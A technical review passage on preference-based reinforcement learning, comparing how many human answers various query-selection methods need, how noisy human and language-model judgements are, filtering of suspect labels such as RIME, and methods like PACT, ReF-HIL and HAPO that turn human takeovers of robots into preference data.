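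The judge never sees a policy that looks bad under every reward model. A program that picks pairs from the recordings may instead use questions to ask which of two poor trajectories is worse.

The table shows how many answers each method needed to find a policy within 20 points of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are averages over six runs.

| Task | Most uncertain pairs from the recordings | Sim-OPRL | Pairs from the real environment |
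| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small artificial task | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer questions on the three middle tasks and 65% fewer on sepsis. If a clinician needed two minutes to compare two courses of treatment, the sepsis questions would take 7.5 hours instead of 21. Clinicians would also see invented patients instead of real records, which helps with privacy.

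The last column shows a method that can act in the environment, which would cut the time needed to answer the sepsis questions to 2.5 hours. It needs fewer answers because it improves its model of the environment while acting. Interaction can therefore partly replace human answers, and more answers are needed when interaction is ruled out.

The savings also depend on the recordings. In a small test task, Pace and colleagues found that the agent needed far more answers when there were few recordings or when the recorded policy was far from the best one. A developer with poor data would therefore need to ask the most questions, despite having the most to gain from correcting the agent.

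### Comparing everything at a few moments

Yu studied a different kind of saving in the method that compares eight trajectories at each time step. Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair at every step requires a very large number of answers. Yu tested two ways to reduce that number. The first compared each trajectory with one random partner at every step. The second compared all the pairs, but only at every tenth step, and the actions in between shared the result. The table shows how much of the final return each version kept.

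| Task and method | One partner, every step (15% of answers) | All pairs, every tenth step (10%) | One partner, every tenth step (1.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander | 98% | 102% | 98% |
| LunarLander, with critic | 98% | 102% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 81% | 99% | 83% |
| HalfCheetah, with critic | 69% | 77% | 64% |

Comparing all pairs at a few moments worked better on HalfCheetah, even though it used fewer answers. When an action is compared with only one other, it gets full credit or full blame from that single comparison. Waiting ten steps loses little because the future return hardly changes in that time. The return of the version with a critic fell by nearly a quarter, perhaps because the critic had too few comparisons to learn from. Even so, its return of about 1,690 was no worse than the roughly 1,470 that the version without a critic reached with the same number of answers.

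Ten percent of the comparisons is still far too many for people to make. The full method needs 10.5 million answers over three million steps on HalfCheetah, so a tenth is 1.05 million, which would take roughly 1,460 hours at five seconds each. Ranking all eight trajectories at once would reduce the time, since one ranking settles all 28 pairs. People would then make 37,500 rankings, which would take 625 hours at a minute each.

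A language model can produce such rankings for much less. In a separate test, Yu had a small Google model rank written descriptions of a simulated lunar landing every 20 steps, for about $5 per million steps of training. If all eight trajectories run equally long, that is about 6,250 rankings at less than a tenth of a cent each. Paying a person $20 an hour to make the same rankings, at one minute each, would cost about $2,100. But the agent trained on the model's rankings landed in only 27% of its attempts, compared with 92% when it learned from error-free comparisons.

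Yu's method requires the agent to act, so these results don't apply directly to OAP. But they suggest that OAP may waste questions when it selects neighbouring steps of the same recording, because the answers are likely to be similar. A developer could test this by allowing only one query in every ten steps.

### Choosing the next question

Other methods choose each question according to how much the answer is likely to teach the learner. In Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the learner has a set of $M$ plausible reward models. For a given pair of trajectories, model $m$ predicts that the first will win with probability $p_m$, and the average prediction is $\bar p$. The expected information gain is

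$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even chance. Suppose there are two models, and they give the first trajectory a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1. Each model is fairly sure of itself, with an uncertainty of 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both models say 50%, the gain is zero, because the trajectories are nearly tied and the answer would be a coin flip. A rule that looked only at the average would rate these two questions equally, and could spend much of a person's time on ties.

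It is hard to keep a set of plausible models up to date while someone waits for the next question. A common solution is to retrain several neural networks after each answer. Zhou and Biyik instead track one network's uncertainty in 200 dimensions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. Each update uses only the latest answer, and training was about five times faster than with five separate networks.

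They tested the method on 12 D4RL tasks with 60 simulated answers each, and it predicted the judge's choices at least as well as four alternatives. They also tried three rules for choosing questions. Only information gain did as well as or better than random questions with all five methods, and each of the other two rules did worse than random with at least one method. But the reward models from all five methods led to policies of similar quality, so better predictions didn't produce better agents.

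Yuan and colleagues tested ways of choosing which comparisons to ask for, using answers from real people. An agent trained on recordings of a Hopper policy's training history scored 42.8 with 100 random comparisons and 63.3 with 100 comparisons on which several reward models disagreed. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions gave 44.5, hardly better than random. The same algorithm scored 87.1 with the full 2,000 comparisons, so choosing by disagreement closed less than half of the gap between 100 random comparisons and the full set. At 12 seconds an answer, 100 comparisons take 20 minutes and 2,000 take nearly seven hours.

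Their paper reports a similar gain in a maze, but that result is unreliable. The score and error margin for random questions are identical to the main experiment's figures for CQL, a different algorithm, trained on 2,000 answers. The figures for the most uncertain pairs also match an entry from that experiment, which suggests a copying error.

Selection may also work less well when many people share the labelling. When Zhou and Biyik repeated their test with crowdsourced answers, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a learner that models a single judge can't represent.

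## How often are human answers wrong, and which errors matter?

In three sets of human comparisons of simulated robots, people's answers contradicted the task's reward between nearly 40% and 60% of the time. The harm depends on which answers are wrong. Mistakes between nearly equal options matter little, but the same number of mistakes spread evenly over all questions can stop an agent from learning. Some apparent mistakes occur because people judge by a different standard from the reward.

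### Five sources of wrong answers

A person can make random slips, such as pressing the wrong key or losing concentration. They may guess when two options are nearly equal, or favour whichever option appears first. Two people may want different things from the robot. A whole group may also agree with each other but judge by a different criterion from the reward researchers use to check their answers.

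| Source of error | How often can it make answers contradict the reward? | Does asking more people help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | Up to 50%, which is pure guessing | Yes |
| Near-ties | Up to 50%, on close pairs only | Yes, but there is little to gain |
| Position bias | Up to 50%, if the order is random | Only if the order varies |
| Disagreement between people | Any rate | It shows the majority view |
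| A different criterion | Any rate | No |

*Similarity as Reward Alignment*, a 2025 paper on learning from unreliable comparisons, puts a realistic rate of disagreement between people at around 25%. It also cites earlier findings that a 10% error rate can significantly reduce an agent's performance. Disagreement and error rates are different measures, though. If two people want exactly the same thing but each independently answers 15% of questions wrong, they will disagree on about 25% of the questions.

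Estimates for comparisons of text vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are noisy in one public data set of human judgements, 39% in another and 48% in a third. It lists fatigue and differing standards among the causes.

### When people contradict the reward more often than chance

Five students taught the Hopper robot to do backflips, knowing only that this was the goal. When Cheng and colleagues compared the students' answers with a reward function that experts had written by hand, nearly 40% were wrong.

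In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), human answers contradicted the task's reward more often when the task was turning a pen with the Adroit hand. They did so in 60% of comparisons for the pen-human data set and 55% for pen-cloned. The paper treats these rates as a measure of noise in the labels.

Carelessness alone can't explain an error rate above 50%, because even a person who guesses every time is wrong only half the time. At 60%, the recorded answers favor the lower-reward option more often than guessing would. People might prefer a secure grip, for example, or a clip that ends with the pen about to reach its target. A mix-up in recording the answers could have the same effect.

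Carelessness also makes such a mismatch look smaller than it is, because slips pull any rate towards 50%. If people slip on 10% of questions and their criterion contradicts the reward in a share $c$ of pairs, the measured rate is

$$0.9\,c + 0.1\,(1-c)$$

For a measured rate of 60%, $c$ is 62.5%. With slips on 20% of questions, it would be 67%.

In a small data set, these rates could arise by chance. If people guessed on 100 comparisons, there would be an 18% chance that at least 55 answers contradicted the reward and a 3% chance that at least 60 did. With 1,000 comparisons, guessing would be very unlikely to produce even a 55% rate.

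Agents trained on these answers still performed well. The method that Yang, Hsu and colleagues propose scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned. DPPO, an earlier method that learns a policy directly from preferences, scored 76.3 and 75.1. This might mean the answers contained useful information that the reward doesn't capture. But the proposed method also imitates the recorded actions on these tasks, so much of its performance may come from the recordings.

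Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping answers at random in four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and averaging the results. Both methods they tested performed worse as the share of flipped answers approached 50%, and the team concludes that poor labels are the main limit on its results with the Adroit hand. However, random flips at 50% leave no information about the reward, while the Adroit answers, which contradict the reward 60% of the time, still contain some, because reversing them all would make 60% agree with it.

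### Why errors near ties cost little

A learner that follows a wrong answer to an action preference query loses the difference in value between the two actions. The table compares two judges. One follows the Bradley-Terry model, and so errs mostly on pairs with close values, while the other errs on 25% of all pairs. The average loss is the error rate times the difference in value.

| Gap in value | Bradley-Terry judge: error rate | Bradley-Terry judge: average loss | 25% error on every pair: average loss |
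| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

With the Bradley-Terry judge, the learner loses at most about 0.28 per answer on average, however large the gap, while with the other judge the loss keeps growing with the gap.

Yu proves a related result for agents that learn by acting and comparing trajectories. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in return between two trajectories from the moment of comparison onward, and let $q(|\Delta|)$ be the chance that the judge picks the wrong one, which must be below one half. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average label is

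$$\text{sign}(\Delta)\left(1-2q(|\Delta|)\right)$$

If correct answers are labeled +1 and wrong ones −1, a judge who errs 25% of the time on every pair reduces the average label from 1 to 0.5. The expected update keeps its direction but is half as large, while individual labels vary as much as before. The agent therefore needs at least four times as many comparisons for the same precision. If the errors fall mainly on near-ties, the labels on clear comparisons keep almost all their strength.

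Position bias doesn't change the update's average direction either, as long as the order of presentation is independent of the agent's actions. But it makes the labels more variable, and answers that depend only on position contain no information about the actions, so the useful part of the update gets weaker.

Yu tested these predictions on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with about 25% of the labels wrong in each case. The scores are average final returns over ten runs.

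| Type of error | Comparisons only | With a critic trained on comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent of the gap | 70 | 259 |
| Near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |
| Picks the first option when unsure | 249 | 263 |

Independent errors cut the return from 262 to 70, although the results varied widely between runs. With the critic, the return was 259. The critic uses only the two current states to predict which trajectory should win, and the program subtracts that prediction from the label. This removes variation unrelated to the action, so the agent can detect a weaker signal.

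A simpler test supports this explanation. In a one-step task with five possible actions, the agent found the best action in all 20 runs despite 30% random flips, both with ordinary noise in the rewards and with occasional extreme rewards. The task was short enough for the agent to average out the flips.

The critic was less reliable on Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a jointed pendulum and scores closer to zero are better. Its average score fell from −86 without errors to −142 with position bias and −177 when the judge picked the first option if unsure. Early attempts at this task can all earn the same return, so such a judge may answer most early questions by position alone.

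OAP is probably more vulnerable to random mistakes than these agents. Yu's agent gets new comparisons at every update, and their errors can cancel out. OAP uses each answer as a target for at least 100,000 training steps, so it relies on RankNet to smooth out mistakes by learning from answers in similar states.

### How accurately do language models judge?

Yu also measured the errors of two small Google language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models judged 2,046 written descriptions of how LunarLander attempts continued from a given moment. Each model scored descriptions from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs and ranked them in groups. The table shows how often the resulting order agreed with the simulator's returns, with ties counting as half right.

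| Model | Scoring | Comparing two | Ranking a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Comparing was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scoring, partly because about half the pairs of scores were ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so it often gave the same score to two attempts that it could rank. On near-ties, all three formats were close to guessing.

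Some of the measured error came from how the simulator assigned reward. When one lander had crashed and the other had not, both models essentially always ranked them correctly. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the models agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of the attempts that ran out of time, the lander was already motionless on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The models' instructions did not mention that rule, so it was reasonable to call those attempts successful.

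A judge's accuracy can also change during training because the agent's behaviour changes. Yu used Flash-Lite as the judge to train agents to land on the left half of the pad. In an advance test, Flash-Lite picked the left landing in 98% of pairs, yet every agent in the first experiment crashed in every episode. Early in training, almost all comparisons are between two crashes, and the descriptions of them left out the lander's speed and whether its legs were touching the ground.

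Adding those details raised accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, while accuracy on near-tied crashes stayed at 53%. The second experiment produced the agents that landed in only 27% of their attempts, although 97% to 100% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left. Yu links the low landing rate to the near-tied crashes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the LunarLander test, where errors near ties did almost no harm. The 22% error rate on clearly different crashes may have contributed more. Or early training may include too few clear comparisons to outweigh the guesses.

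### A weak oracle is not like a tired crowd

An oracle can be wrong in a perfectly consistent way. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this with a true reward that is a weighted sum of features, $r^*(x)=w\cdot x$. A human annotator in the simulation judges by the true reward plus a random error on each question. A biased teacher makes no random errors but uses slightly wrong weights:

$$r^f(x)=(w+\mu v)\cdot x$$

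Here $v$ is a fixed direction and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bias. Because the features in this simulation are independent and normally distributed, the teacher's error rate is the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180°. At 45°, the teacher misjudges 25% of pairs.

If nine people each make independent slips on 25% of questions, their majority vote is wrong only about 5% of the time. A biased teacher with the same error rate is still wrong 25% of the time when asked nine times, because it repeats the same mistakes. However, its answers are consistent, so a network such as RankNet can learn them accurately and give similar targets in similar states, whereas random slips can give similar states conflicting targets.

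This matters for OAP's test on two Hopper tasks, where even oracles whose own policies scored below 50 helped the agent more than live steps did. Yang and colleagues conclude that OAP tolerates faulty answers well. They cite their error bound in support, but its proof contains a mistake.

The agents outscored these weak oracles, since they beat fine-tuned agents that reached 57.8 and 76.3. This is possible because a policy's score doesn't measure how well its value function compares actions. An oracle with a poor policy may still rank an action that keeps the robot upright above one that makes it fall, so an oracle whose policy scores 45 could give mostly correct answers. The test shows that OAP can learn from a mediocre but consistent judge, but it doesn't cover random mistakes, tired judges, or disagreement within a group.

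Disagreement may also undermine methods for choosing questions. Zhou and Biyik compared active selection with random questions for five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty. With simulated answers from a single judge, about 5% to 15% of them wrong, active selection gave a statistically clear benefit for three of the five. With answers from crowdworkers recruited by Yuan and colleagues, it gave no benefit for any.

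The workers' differing preferences are a likely reason. Suppose half of them prefer a fast robot and half a steady one. A choice between a faster robot and a steadier one looks highly informative because plausible reward models predict different answers. But the answer depends on which worker sees the question, so the learner can use up its queries on pairs the group will never agree on. Yuan and colleagues did find a benefit from active selection on one Hopper task using the same kind of answers. They measured the final agent's score, while Zhou and Biyik measured how well the model predicted answers across 12 tasks, so the two results don't directly conflict.

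### Filtering suspect answers

RIME, the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues tested with the five students, tries to detect wrong answers during training. Its reward model predicts the probability $p$ of each answer it has received, and the program calculates a surprise score, $-\ln p$. It trusts answers whose score is below a threshold:

$$-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the answers the program kept at the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the surprise scores, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weight $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1, so the filter becomes stricter over time. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ has reached 1, the threshold is 1.24. The program then keeps answers that the model gave a probability of at least 29%, reverses those below 0.1%, and ignores the rest.

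The filter works only if the reward model is already fairly good, so RIME trains the model before people answer any queries, using an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with simulated judges whose answers they flipped at random. The first two rows of the table show returns and the third shows success rates.

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice as many answers |
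| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

When 30% of the answers were wrong, doubling the number of answers recovered much of the lost performance, but not all of it. RIME still did much better than PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. With the larger number of answers, PEBBLE reached 431 on Walker and 22% on the button task.

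Given these results, it is surprising that 100 answers from students with an error rate of nearly 40% were enough to teach Hopper to do backflips. The students' mistakes may have fallen mostly on close pairs, or the experts' reward function may have measured backflip quality poorly. Either way, a simulation that reverses answers at random would not reliably show how an agent learns from real people.

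Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that follow a pattern. Their simulated judges made more mistakes when two trajectories looked alike, when the robot's torques differed greatly in size, or when the learned reward model gave the two options similar scores. In some of these settings, RIME did significantly worse than with randomly flipped answers. Algorithms with no filter outperformed it in most settings. RIME's filter can catch a random mistake because it conflicts with answers to similar questions, but when those answers are wrong in the same way, the reward model learns the mistake and the filter keeps it.

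One of their error types resembles Yu's near-ties but is harsher. It reverses every answer below a certain margin, so the judge is always wrong there instead of guessing. Yu's proposition doesn't cover this case because it requires an error rate below 50% at every gap.

Filtering is even less useful when people judge by a different criterion from the reward. If they contradict the reward in 60% of comparisons because they care about something else, a filter may learn their criterion and discard the answers that agree with the reward. If a group is divided, the filter may discard the minority's answers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* builds a representation of all the preferred trajectories together, rather than judging pairs one at a time, and rewards behaviour that resembles it. This kept performance consistent across the error rates tested. But if people preferred those trajectories for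 reasons that the reward leaves out, the agent will learn those reasons too.

### Teaching people how to judge

Another remedy is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game, then tried to get them to choose segments by either summed reward or regret. Regret measures how far a segment falls short of the best decisions.

In the first experiment, 124 people compared segments. Some saw each segment's summed reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Each display moved answers significantly towards the preference model based on the number shown. The rewards learned from these answers were also usually better, in that agents trained on them more often reached near-optimal performance. But calculating either number requires the reward function, and if that is already available, there is no need to learn it from people's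 answers.

In the second, more practical experiment, ten people learned to calculate summed reward, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten were a control group. Each person then judged 50 pairs without seeing any numbers. Training again moved people significantly towards the model they had learned, but only regret training led to better learned rewards. Agents trained on the summed-reward group's answers did comparatively poorly. Making answers more consistent with an algorithm's assumptions therefore doesn't always make them more useful.

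When people applied their training to a new game, summed-reward training still had a significant effect, but regret training did not. People in the regret group also reported more difficulty focusing and following the method. This is a problem for action preference queries because they ask about long-run value, which requires the kind of judgement that was harder to transfer.

Changing only the wording of the question is much easier but less reliable. None of these methods would resolve a disagreement about what the robot should do, because everyone in the experiments had learned the same rewards.

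### Errors in online feedback

Live trials also give misleading results. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another on average, but the return after either varies with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent tries each action once, the worse one will have the higher return 47% of the time. The agent would need about 91 trials of each to pick the better action 75% of the time. A human judge who is right 75% of the time on such a pair would be as reliable as those 91 trials of each action. A critic can reduce the number of trials needed by combining experience from similar states.

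Having few trials also makes results erratic when success is rare. Across five runs in Yang and colleagues' smallest maze, online fine-tuning averaged 72.8 with a spread of 36.8, while OAP, which uses preference queries, averaged 90.4 with a spread of 5.2. OAP was less steady in one of the medium mazes, where it averaged 54.5 with a spread of 23.3.

More trials average out noisy returns but can't correct a reward that leaves out part of the goal. In Yu's task of landing on the left half of the pad, agents trained with PPO on the original reward, which doesn't depend on the side, ended on the left in 52% of the attempts that didn't crash. With error-free comparisons based on the full goal, the figure was 80%.

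Rewards can also be wrong when a program checks an agent's answers, as in much language model training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the checking program, which it describes as often fixable, from mistakes in the reference answers, which it describes as a persistent problem in large data sets. An agent trained on a wrong reference answer gets the same misleading reward every time it tries the question, much as a biased oracle repeats its errors.

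Preference queries don't protect OAP from a misspecified reward, because its critic still learns from the recorded rewards. If people judge by a different criterion, their answers and the critic push the policy in different directions. The answers would then appear to harm the agent when its performance is measured by that reward, even if people were right about what it should do. A developer who finds people contradicting the reward in 60% of comparisons needs to ask them why before training on both.

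## Can human interventions during live operation supply the preferences?

A person supervising a working robot can intervene by taking over the controls when it is about to do something wrong. The takeover implies that the person's action is better than the robot's in that state, so it expresses a preference without a query. Several recent methods turn takeovers into preference data, and they often do better than imitating the person's corrections. These methods make online training more efficient but still require it, because a person can only take over from a robot that is running.

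| | Action preference query | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the state? | A program, from the recordings | The person, from the states the robot reaches |
| Which actions does it compare? | The recorded action and the agent's | The person's own action and the robot's |
| Who bears the risk? | Nobody, while the person answers | The robot and anyone or anything near it |
| What else does the learner observe? | Nothing | What happens after the person's action, and when they stepped in |

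The observed outcome matters most for the critic. CQ2L's critic penalty can keep raising the estimate for an endorsed action that nobody has tried. After a takeover, the robot carries out the person's action, so the critic gets a real reward and next state for it. The robot never carries out the action it had chosen itself, so the critic still has no outcome to correct its estimate for that action.

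Takeovers also provide the opposite kind of feedback from OAP's queries. An answer to a query changes OAP's training only if it favours the agent's action, whereas a takeover always counts against the robot's action.

### Taking back the credit for a rescue

Many robot tasks give a reward only at the end. If the robot drifts off course and a person rescues the attempt, the attempt still counts as a success, and Bellman updates can pass credit for that success back to the steps that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PACT that removes some of this credit. PACT builds on HIL-SERL, an established system that trains a policy and critic on demonstrations, human takeovers and the robot's own experience.

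PACT first finds the poor segment. Before online training, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, with a target of 0.5 at the halfway point of a demonstration. After a successful attempt with a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The poor segment starts at that point, step $t_a$, and ends at step $t_r$, where the first of three consecutive rises in estimated progress begins. If there are no such rises, it ends just before the takeover.

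The program then measures how far the critic contradicts the person. At the takeover state $s_h$, it compares the critic's estimates for the robot's action $a^\pi$ and the person's action $a^H$:

$$\Delta=\max\left(Q(s_h,a^\pi)-Q(s_h,a^H),\,0\right)$$

If the critic already prefers the person's action, $\Delta$ is zero and the targets stay as they are. Otherwise, PACT subtracts a share of the gap from the Bellman target of each step in the poor segment:

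$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))-\omega_t\Delta,\qquad \omega_t=\exp\left(-\beta\,\frac{t_r-t}{t_r-t_a}\right)$$

The weight $\omega_t$ rises to 1 at the end of the segment, where the actions are most likely to have prompted the takeover. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.98 and $\beta$ to 3.

Suppose success is worth 1 and the poor segment runs from step 20 to step 30, with no reward at any step. The person takes over at step 31, where the critic values the robot's action at 0.80 and the person's at 0.60, so $\Delta$ is 0.20.

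| Step | Ordinary target | Weight | Target after one correction | Value if the gap stays at 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.641 | 0.05 | 0.631 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.709 | 0.22 | 0.664 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.784 | 1.00 | 0.584 | 0.58 |

At step 30, the corrected target is close to 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588, which is what the critic would have computed from the person's action. At earlier steps, the corrections can accumulate, because the lower value at step 30 reduces the target for step 29, which is then reduced again by its own correction, and so on. If the policy would repeat the recorded actions, as the last column assumes, the value at step 20 falls by 0.64, more than three times the original gap. In practice the gap should shrink as the critic learns, which would limit the fall.

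PACT also trains the policy directly on each takeover. Writing $\bar a$ for the policy's average action in that state, it adds the loss

$$\left\|\bar a-a^H\right\|^2+\frac{1}{\left\|\bar a-a^\pi\right\|^2+\epsilon}$$

which pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from the robot's earlier one. This can exaggerate small corrections. If the two actions differ by only 0.1 in one dimension and $\epsilon$ is tiny, the loss is lowest about 1.03 away from the robot's action, far beyond the person's. The critic and the weight on this loss determine how far the policy actually moves.

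Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. The intervention rate is the share of training steps that the person controlled.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, PACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85.0% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Inserting a block | 73.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
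| Picking up a toy banana | 67.0% | 95.0% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Moving an object to a plate | 55.0% | 70.0% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

The peg task accounts for over 40% of the total gain in success. On the other four tasks, average success rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. Average training time also fell from 81 minutes to 63.

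Both parts of PACT seem to contribute. After 30 minutes on the insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the direct policy loss.

The critic's values are harder to assess. On the poor segments of rescued attempts, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. However, those returns include the person's rescue, and the robot would probably have earned less on its own, so some of PACT's apparent pessimism may be accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction indicates a direction but not a precise value for each step.

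### When the ranking is right but the values are wrong

PACT stops correcting the critic once the critic ranks the person's action first. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that human actions "can remain undervalued even with relative ranking". Suppose the person's action is worth 0.80, but the critic estimates it at 0.30 and the robot's at 0.20. The ranking is correct, so $\Delta$ is zero. But the target for the preceding step is at most 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294, whereas the true value of the person's action would give 0.784. Ordinary Bellman updates can eventually fix this, but in a long task the reward for success takes many updates to reach the early steps.

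ReF-HIL gets the missing level from outcomes. It trains a separate critic and a reference policy with IQL, using demonstrations and takeovers that the person carried through to success. The separate critic also learns from attempts that ended in states a person marked as unrecoverable. The main critic then splits each Q-value into two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=B(s)+U(s,a)$$

Here $B(s)$ is the value of the reference policy's action, and $U(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ over it. Two losses train these parts separately. (The full method averages both over several time horizons.) If $I(s)$ is the separate critic's value for the reference action, they are

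$$\max\left(I(s)-B(s),\,0\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\left(c+U(s,a),\,0\right)$$

The loss on the left makes $I$ a floor for $B$. If $I$ is 0.80 and $B$ is 0.30, the loss is 0.25 and training raises $B$. If $B$ is 0.90, the loss is zero, so the robot can still learn that it can do better than the person did. The loss on the right pushes the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover below the value of the reference action by a small margin $c$.

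ReF-HIL also learns which actions resemble human ones in each state. Among these, the policy can pursue higher values without being penalized for departing from the person's action. The critic assigns all other actions values below the reference action's. This restriction doesn't always help, since removing it raised success on a gear assembly task from 95% to 100%.

On five real-robot tasks, ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials, while HIL-SERL never exceeded 16.7%. Removing the value losses lowered ReF-HIL's success rate at routing two cables from 95.0% to 46.7%. After five minutes of training, the critic's average error on one successful cable-routing attempt was 0.136 with those losses and 0.648 without them, mostly because it undervalued the early steps.

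This supports the objection, but it doesn't show how much the floor adds to a correct ranking, because the test removed both the floor and the ranking loss at once. Luo and colleagues didn't compare ReF-HIL with PACT, and the scores in the two papers aren't comparable because HIL-SERL averaged 58% on PACT's tasks and 5% on ReF-HIL's.

### Training or guiding the policy directly

Other methods use takeovers to change the robot's actions without correcting a critic, so they don't need a reward for each step.

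Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, work with large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Their method, HAPO, labels the ten robot actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, human or robot, as desirable. It doesn't need pairs of actions from the same state, which are hard to collect because a robot can't return to the moment of the takeover and try its own action. For each action, training compares the new policy with the one that collected the data:

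$$r=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

HAPO raises $r$ for desirable actions and lowers it for undesirable ones. It gives more weight to desirable actions that the model still predicts badly and to undesirable actions that are still close to the model's predictions.

In *predictive preference learning*, one takeover produces several preferences. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the person where the agent is heading over the next ten steps. If the person takes over, the program copies the preference for their action to the current state and to the next $L$ states the agent would have reached. The policy then learns from the loss

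$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\pi(a^H\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a^\pi\mid s)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and from ordinary imitation of the person. A car heading for an obstacle can thus learn to steer away in states closer to the obstacle that it never entered.

The copied labels become less reliable further ahead, because a gentle turn that was enough at the moment of the takeover may be too little four steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent falls short of the person:

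$$O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures errors in the copied labels, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the labelled states differ from those the agent visits. A larger $L$ increases the label errors but covers more of the states the agent visits. In the driving simulator, an $L$ of four steps worked best. With a real person supervising, the agent reached the destination in 76% of tests after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for PVP, an earlier method that learns values from takeovers. The person controlled 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP.

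*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged. It takes ten consecutive actions from a human takeover and has the policy generate ten of its own from the same starting state. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a separate network to score the human sequence higher. When the robot later builds a sequence of actions from random noise, the gradient of this score shifts each stage towards actions a person would prefer.

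All three papers compare preference learning with imitation of human corrections:

| Method and test | Starting policy | Imitation | With preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAPO, four simulated arm tasks | 40.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Predictive preference learning, simulated driving with a trained model as supervisor | Not applicable | 42% | 81% |
| PreferenceFlow, four real insertion tasks | 69.0% | 84.5% | 90.5% |

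The preferences therefore seem to provide information about what to avoid that the person's actions alone do not. The evidence is weakest for PreferenceFlow, whose lead over imitation is 12 successes in 200 trials. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

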